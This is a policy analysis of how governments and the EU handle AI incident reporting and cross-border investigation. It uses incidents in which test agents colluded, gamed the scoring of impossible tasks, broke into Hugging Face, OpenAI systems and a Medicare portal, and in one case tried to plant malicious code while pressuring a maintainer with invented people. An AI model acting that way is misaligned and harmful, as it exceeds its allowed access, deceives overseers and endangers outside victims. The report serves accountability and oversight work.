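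On 29 September OpenAI published an apology, admitting that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again in October to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A company may prefer a clear duty because it can then show that it reported on time. OpenAI's willingness still makes it harder for other developers to claim that such a law would be unworkable.

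### A gap in the reporting rules

Australia already had rules on reporting cyber incidents, but they applied to the victims. Operators of certain critical infrastructure must report attacks on their own systems, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. A company that pays a ransom to hackers must report the payment within 72 hours under the Cyber Security Act, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. In the Medicare case, the victim did not know about the breach, and OpenAI had no duty to tell it.

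The government had not originally planned to write new rules for AI companies. Its National AI Plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory controls on high-risk AI. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. But in July, Albanese promised to legislate national AI standards, and the government set up an Office of AI to oversee them. The government therefore planned the law before it learned of the breach, though the breach has made the law more urgent and shaped its contents.

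### The review and the planned law

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists five subjects:

- what companies and agencies should have to report, when and to whom;
- how the government shares information and escalates an AI incident;
- what AI companies should have to tell the government during an incident;
- whether existing laws and penalties deter such incidents;
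- how to protect government networks.

The department worked with Services Australia, ASD, the coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. These agencies knew the facts, but they were also reviewing their own performance. The government has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place ...". Nobody outside the government can check this claim against the report, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government learned about the break-in from OpenAI. Some of the report probably needs to stay secret, such as details of how ASD detects intruders, but an account of who should have telephoned whom on 11 September would not help a hacker.

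The government published the 18 recommendations on 10 November, and said it accepted them all and had started work. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting, but Recommendation 3 only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date.

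Recommendation 4 is to protect developers who report incidents and near misses promptly. Australia already limits what the government may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks, and the new protection could work in a similar way. Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, and a new offence for a company that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent" harm caused by its model. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a crime to establish the new offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them.

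The package also covers the government itself, including guidance for agencies on how to escalate incidents, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report. The Medicare portal will not return, and its public data is moving to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected open data website. This is consistent with the Department of Home Affairs' advice to agencies that they could stay protected without the most advanced AI models if they fixed long-neglected security basics, as reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

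The government also announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. It will consider six duties for AI companies: keeping security controls in place from development to deployment, managing serious risks, notifying the government quickly of incidents, allowing independent evaluation, publishing safety frameworks, and adapting when standards change. Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The institute would then have a much stronger claim to see a model than it had in September, because a developer that refused could face a penalty from the regulator. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the skilled people for this work will come from.

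Albanese expects to publish details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce the law in parliament in 2027. The government has not yet said how quickly a company would have to report. The length of the reporting period matters, and so does when it starts. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour limit from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which only better monitoring by the company or the government could have done.

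Enforcement against a foreign company is also uncertain. OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, which gives a regulator some leverage over it, but its models and records are mostly elsewhere. The government hopes to persuade developers to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give the authorities more "access and influence".

### What an international body could have changed

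Albanese said further hacks by AI agents had strengthened the case for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). The review's terms of reference also mention Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents. Suppose an international body had already existed in June, with a directory of national contacts, a standard report form and a system for alerting its members, but no power over companies.

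It could not have prevented the break-in, because it would not have been monitoring OpenAI's tests or Services Australia's server. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might have prompted a warning, but that happened weeks later.

After that attack, an early alert could have been very useful. OpenAI could have told the body which internet addresses its agents used and when the tests ran. National cyber agencies could have passed these details to website owners, who could have searched their logs for them. Services Australia still had logs to search in September, so it might have found the agent's visit before OpenAI did. OpenAI could have warned people before working out what its agents had done, but it would have had to admit publicly, or at least to many governments, that it did not know.

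From 12 August, when OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal, the body could have pointed to an agreed deadline. This voluntary deadline might have embarrassed OpenAI into acting sooner, but the company could have ignored it. A national law with a penalty would be more dependable.

If OpenAI had sent the email straight to ASD, the agency would have heard up to five and a half days earlier. ASD's cyber centre is already easy to find, so the benefit of a known contact point would come from a firm expectation that developers use it whenever one of their agents breaks into something abroad, and that someone there reads the messages at night and at weekends.

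A common reporting form might have helped more than the directory. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would, and its email joined a queue of tips from the public. A form could ask at the top whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, whose system did it and whether the flaw is still open. Staff reading the answers would have seen that this was an intrusion by a major AI company's system. The form could also go automatically to the cyber agency, the coordinator and the AI institute, so Gallagher's office would not have had to handle the matter by text message on a Saturday.

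Even if all this had worked perfectly, the contact point and the form could have saved at most nine of the 92 days before the prime minister's office found out, because OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83.

Some of those nine days also involved work that no foreign body could do. Someone with access to the server had to confirm the flaw. Executives at Services Australia, who had the authority to switch the portal off, had to weigh the risk against the needs of the researchers who used the statistics. ASD could search for other intruders using intelligence that it would not share with a body that had many member countries.

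An international body also could not have decided whether OpenAI had committed an offence under Australian law, fined the company or referred it to the police. Australian authorities have so far done none of these things, but voters can hold ministers responsible for that. When Senator Payman asked for the emails, Gallagher had to respond to a request from parliament, whereas an international secretariat would have had no obligation to reply.

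## Incidents caused by tests: who investigates across borders

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was searching its records after a larger incident. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Later that month, agents the British AI Security Institute was testing targeted real people and organisations on the internet. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders in either case. Both times, the organisation that ran the test largely controlled what outsiders could learn about the incident.

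### How OpenAI learned about its own agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

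Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that safeguards on proprietary models blocked Hugging Face's requests, so it used a Chinese model to analyse the attack.

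OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm about a later intrusion into its own systems. The company then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, according to the blogger Simon Willison's reconstruction from an OpenAI conference talk (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

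OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident because agents had overloaded an internal service. The responders did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed after repairs.

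### An investigation by invitation

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI also hired or consulted outside advisers to check its understanding of what the agents had done, but OpenAI (2026) names only the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour with three investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

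OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine (26 June to 13 July). It could also remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

A month earlier METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, and its access at OpenAI fell well short of that.

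| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A way to search the training data | No examination of how the behaviour arose in training |
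| Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the internal model either. It gave the investigators six days instead of the two originally planned. The extra time mattered, because Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days and that they understood some of the main ideas only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

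The team had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' reasoning uncritically. The investigators checked what they could, but could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

Even so, the outside investigators changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI had first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents had already found the solutions but expected the automated scorer to reject them, so they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A company that believed the first explanation might hide its solutions better, which would not have stopped these agents.

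They did not investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion spread or whether the planned repairs would work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the part they covered was "arguably not even the most important", because the agents had gone on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would improve its support for future investigations.

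METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. They say this affected some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about future invitations.

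### What governments did

OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It is unclear what the FBI did with Hugging Face's report. On 23 July, Reuters (2026) quoted a White House official as saying the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress proposed one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits.

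Alabama's attorney general went further and issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that the attorney general's office was examining whether OpenAI's controls had broken the state's consumer protection laws. Those laws are an odd basis for investigating agents that attacked another company, but they allowed him to compel evidence, which METR could not do.

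Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September and asked OpenAI for documents by 1 October. He accused the company of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue. METR's report could neither confirm nor refute this because the question was outside its scope, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. TechSpot reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI, asking about its restrictions on the investigators. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear at a hearing on 30 September. The hearing closed without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

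Several public bodies asked questions, but none had the job of finding out what had happened. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in September that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The new body could demand documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a defined trigger, limit it to the incident in question and guard certain confidential information (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises the proposal).

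### When the evaluator causes the incident

The British institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks it was comparing. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, the earliest on 25 July.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. About a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, although most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but admitted that harm had been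 narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI published its *Incident Report* in early August. Before that, it told GitHub, where the agent had tried to add the code, about the incident and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users. It also contacted other affected parties. The public summary does not mention telling the police or any foreign government, though GitHub's users could be in any country.

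The institute openly acknowledged its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. Some instructions were wrong and made the task seem impossible to the agent within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, so the problem was caught by general security monitoring instead.

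The institute has since promised to make evaluators justify internet access each time, introduce monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and check that tasks are solvable as intended. It is also auditing past tests for behaviour it may have missed. METR was to review the incident independently, but the two organisations had not agreed the scope when the institute published its account.

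Contractors can also cause such incidents. OpenAI disclosed that during a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol treated a real website as part of the simulation and exploited it. A misconfiguration had given the model internet access, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

### Should evaluators judge their own incidents?

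The institute had to decide how much of the blame belonged to the models and how much to its own test. It has an interest in finding that the models were responsible, because that would make the incident an important discovery and show why the institute exists, whereas finding that the test was responsible would embarrass a government body that advises others on safe testing.

Its account gives weight to both. The institute says the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task. This may well be right, but someone else should check it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators even suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. An independent finding would answer them better than the institute's own assurances.

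If the institute judges a model severely, it could also lose access to the next one, and severe findings about its own conduct could lead to cuts in its funding or staff.

The argument for letting it investigate anyway is that few others could. The staff who built the test knew what normal behaviour looked like and began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. An outside team would have needed time to learn the system, as METR's did at OpenAI. A new investigating body would also have to recruit from the small group of experts who already work for AI companies, institutes and non-profits, and it might have little to do between serious incidents.

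METR shows how small this group is. It already works with the British institute and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office, and it also runs its own tests. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during those tests. METR is a capable reviewer and independent of the British government, but it already knows the people whose work it would be judging.

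A sensible compromise is to divide the work by stage. The evaluator should stop the test, warn those affected and preserve the records, since nobody else can do so as quickly. Another body should then determine the cause and publish the findings. The evaluator's staff should help it but have no veto. Britain could start with a small permanent office that borrows experts uninvolved in the test, including some from institutes abroad. This would cost much less than a second AI Security Institute.

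### The aviation rule

Countries settled a similar problem for air accidents long ago. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the state where an accident happened responsible for investigating it. The states where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the airline's home state, may each send an accredited representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage and other evidence, and can bring advisers, often from the manufacturer. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately.

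Suppose a Canadian company uses an American model to run an agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Brazil.

| Role in aviation | Counterpart in the example |
|---|---|
| State of occurrence, which leads | Brazil |
| State of design | United States |
| State of manufacture | United States, where the developer trained the model |
| State of the operator | Canada |
| State of registry | None, because there is no international register of models |

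Much of this works well. Brazil has the damaged computers, knows what the hospital needs and is accountable to the patients. The Americans know the model, and the Canadians know what the agent was supposed to do. The rule would also ease the British institute's conflict of interest. Britain was the operator in its incident, so if the harm occurred elsewhere, someone else would lead the investigation and the institute would assist.

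The first problem is access to evidence. After a crash, most of the wreckage is in the country leading the investigation. After an AI incident, Brazil would have the hospital's logs, but the model and perhaps the records of its reasoning would be in the United States. OpenAI let METR study its agents' records only at OpenAI's offices. Brazil could ask the US government for help, but a promise of access would mean little unless Congress gave some agency the power to make developers provide it. Brazilian investigators might also need an American export licence to run the model.

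The United States would also have to decide whom to send. In aviation it sends the NTSB, which has legal powers, technical staff and independence from the regulator. For AI, the FBI has the legal powers and CAISSI has more of the technical knowledge, but neither combines the two in the way Arnold and Llerena propose.

It can be hard to say where an AI incident happened. OpenAI's agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions and used accounts on four other services. If each affected country led its own investigation, a developer might face dozens at once. Annex 13 lets the state leading an investigation delegate it to another state. That could help here and would also suit countries without investigators, but the countries would have to agree on whom to trust.

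A crash is usually obvious, but a country may not know that an agent has broken into anything. An AI version of the rule would therefore need to require the operator's or developer's state to notify the others as soon as it learns of a breach. Until investigators know the source, they also have to treat the intrusion as a possible crime or an attack by a foreign state. The police and intelligence services would be involved from the start, and they could not share everything they know with every representative.

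The rule would have changed very little in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States, so one government would have filled almost every role. The country where the developers are based most needs an AI accident investigator.

### The industry's own exchange

Companies have proposed a way to learn from incidents without waiting for governments. On 4 August 2026, members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the draft. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations promptly and analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests, rules for detecting similar behaviour and advice on responding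 to it. It would be governed independently so that no single company controlled the findings.

Near misses may be its most useful subject. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that an agent that probes a boundary but fails to cross it never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would want to know. Ordinary systems for reporting software flaws don't suit near misses, because there may be no flaw to patch. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to admit near misses, and engineers in any country could use the published tests.

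But SAFE could share only what a company had recognised and chosen to report. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May, but its incident team did not understand them in July. Confidential reports would also do little for the public. At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Companies are least likely to volunteer this information when they have made a serious mistake.

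SAFE's backers want it to focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement, and to respect existing legal duties. That leaves governments to demand records from a company that refuses to share them, check whether its account is true, decide on penalties, and make sure that a victim outside the alliance hears about a breach. Governments are also needed for questions that can't be answered without secret information. When Hugging Face contacted the FBI, it did not know whether the attack came from a criminal gang, a foreign state or a test gone wrong. Other companies could have compared the attack with ones they had seen, but they could not have checked it against classified intelligence.

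## The European Union: what moves to Brussels and what stays with member states

In the Hugging Face case, no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. The European Union comes closer with its AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, which can demand a developer's records, test its model and fine the company. No other group of countries has moved so much of this work to a shared institution. But the 27 member states still have to help a power company whose control room has stopped working, and they keep their own intelligence on who might be responsible.

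### The AI Office's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act gives the Commission four main powers, which it exercises largely through the AI Office.

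1. Requesting information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. Evaluating the model. The Office can do this if a company's documents don't settle whether it obeys the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* notes that it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
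3. Restricting the model. The Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.
4. Imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office can require access to a model, whereas the British institute has to ask for it. The Office may still be slower, because it must first request documents, find them inadequate and consult 27 governments. That would be hard to do in the six days within which the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview. The Office's powers also do not give other EU bodies access, so ENISA still had a long wait for Mythos 5.

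In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office's inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that refuses to comply risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

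If a company refuses to let the inspectors in, they need help from national authorities, possibly the police. Where national law requires a warrant, a national judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The Omnibus also left national regulators in charge of several kinds of system, including AI for courts, police, border forces and the management of critical infrastructure, even when one company makes both the system and the model.

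### When a model's developer reports an incident

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

In the EU, a developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. This wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, doesn't define undue delay, so the deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

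| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A reasonable suspicion of a link to the model is enough to require a report.

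OpenAI took 29 days to report the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. If the portal had been in an EU country and the break-in had counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days.

The Commission has also published a form for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the form makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, lawyers might advise a company to spend the first two days working out how to disclose as little as possible.

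### Reports that have reached Brussels

In early September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, after journalists asked about DseWiki, a German website for software developers that anyone can edit. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to save results and leave clues for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

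The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had found its agents.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but it is unclear whether this was a separate report. Either way, there is little evidence that the system works, only confirmed reports from one company about incidents that became public anyway.

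The Office has made wider use of its power to request information. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

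The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether it covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers disagree, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

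Regulators badly need to hear about incidents involving only unreleased models, even though these seem like the weakest case for a duty to report, because developers often switch off safeguards during tests. Excluding unreleased models would make sense if they always stayed in the laboratory, but OpenAI's agents got out.

### When the maker of a high-risk system reports an incident

Article 73 of the Act applies instead to companies that make "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component of an electricity network. These companies may have built their systems on someone else's model. They report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, a national regulator that can order unsafe products off the market.

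Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* lists four outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The maker must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The maker may send an incomplete report first.

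The maker must then investigate, but until it tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. It must also immediately notify the Commission, which therefore learns of these incidents after the regulator does.

The Omnibus reversed that order for high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises. Their makers report to the Office, which must promptly inform the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland makes a system that injures someone in Poland, the Office must inform the Irish authorities, but the rule does not mention the Polish ones. Officials would probably contact Poland anyway, but the law should not rely on them doing so.

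Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has had almost no practical effect yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the first of those dates, no system is legally high-risk, so no maker has to report. The main reasons the Omnibus gives for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would receive the reports. It did not postpone the duties of model developers.

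Even after those dates, a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, its maker and users have until August 2030 to comply.

### The cyber route for a power company

A power company that needs help restoring electricity uses the older route under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, because neither of these reports provides that help. It must report a "significant" incident, which means one that causes or could cause severe disruption to its services, heavy financial loss or considerable damage to others.

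The company sends an early warning to its national CSIRT or competent authority within 24 hours of learning of the incident. In it, the company states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. A fuller notification with a first assessment follows within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. These duties take effect through national laws, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 member states that had not fully passed theirs.

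NIS2 also requires the CSIRT or authority to respond to the company, if possible within 24 hours of the early warning, with initial feedback and, on request, practical advice on limiting the damage. Article 73 does not require market regulators to advise anyone. Of the AI and cyber rules, only NIS2 entitles an operator to accountable advice, and that advice comes from a national body.

EU-level bodies connect the national ones:

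- The CSIRTs network brings together the national teams and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. A member that may be affected by an incident can ask the others for information, and members can agree on a joint response. The Commission only observes.
- EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, links the officials who manage cyber crises in each country. It deals with incidents that are too big for one country or that seriously affect at least two. It builds a shared picture of the crisis and helps ministers make decisions, but it can't give orders to a power company.
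- ENISA provides the secretariat for both. Every three months it also receives a summary of significant incidents from each country, with the data anonymised and combined.

Under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, the EU can also send help from a reserve of private incident responders, but only if a member state asks for it. The member state's own authorities stay in charge.

### A blackout and the reports it triggers

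Suppose that in December 2026 an electricity distributor in Slovenia lets an AI agent control switching on its network. A German firm built the agent on an American developer's model. The agent opens circuit breakers in the wrong order, burns out a large transformer and leaves 80,000 homes without power for nine hours.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Duty in force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
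| Slovenian distributor, under NIS2 | National CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Yes |
| Slovenian distributor, under NIS2 | Its customers, where appropriate | Without undue delay | Yes |
| Slovenian CSIRT or authority, under NIS2 | Other affected countries and ENISA, if the incident crosses a border | Without undue delay | Yes |
| American developer, under Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, if the incident is serious |
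| Slovenian distributor, as user of a high-risk system | The German firm first, then any importer or distributor of the agent and the Slovenian market regulator | Immediately | No; from December 2027 |
| German firm, under Article 73 | Slovenian market regulator | 2 to 15 days | No; from December 2027 |
| Slovenian market regulator, under Article 73 | Commission | Immediately | No; from December 2027 |

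Other laws require further reports in some circumstances. If the agent had also exposed customers' personal data, the distributor would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If an attacker had hijacked the agent, the electricity sector's cybersecurity code might apply. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to tell a national CSIRT and ENISA about severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The German firm might have to report under that law if the agent's security had failed, but probably not if the agent had simply made a bad decision.

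The two-day deadline applies only to disruption that is "serious and irreversible". A nine-hour blackout may not qualify, because the power comes back. The ruined transformer strengthens the case that the disruption is irreversible, or at least counts as harm to property, which allows 15 days. A cautious company would report within two days. NIS2 does not require disruption to be irreversible, so the distributor must report the blackout even if it causes no permanent damage.

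The American developer may also not know that its model was involved, since its customer is the German firm. The developer's deadline starts when it finds out, which could be a week later if the German firm takes that long to find the cause.

The German firm also may not have to report from December 2027. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. An agent that controls circuit breakers probably meets that condition, but one that only predicts demand may not. An agent already on the market before that date would be exempt until its design changed significantly.

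### One report or several?

Central reporting saves work when one product causes incidents in several member states. If the same model disrupted companies in 12 of them, its developer could send one report to the AI Office instead of explaining the model to 12 regulators. The Office could also notice that a small fault in Slovenia resembles one in Portugal, a similarity that either country might miss on its own. A small country can also benefit from the Office's power to examine the model without setting up its own testing institute.

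EU law already removes some duplicate reporting. Banks report major computer incidents under a law for their sector, so an incident involving their AI systems needs a second report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A power company that builds its own agent may benefit from the same exception. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, data protection law and several other laws.

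The argument against central reporting is that it puts the AI Office between the people who know about a danger and those who have to act on it. Three hours into the blackout, the Slovenian CSIRT would want to know whether other distributors should switch off the same agent. The developer's report might reach the AI Office two days later, and Article 55 sets no deadline for passing it on. The formal procedures are slower still. If a national regulator suspects that a company has broken the rules on a system that only the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

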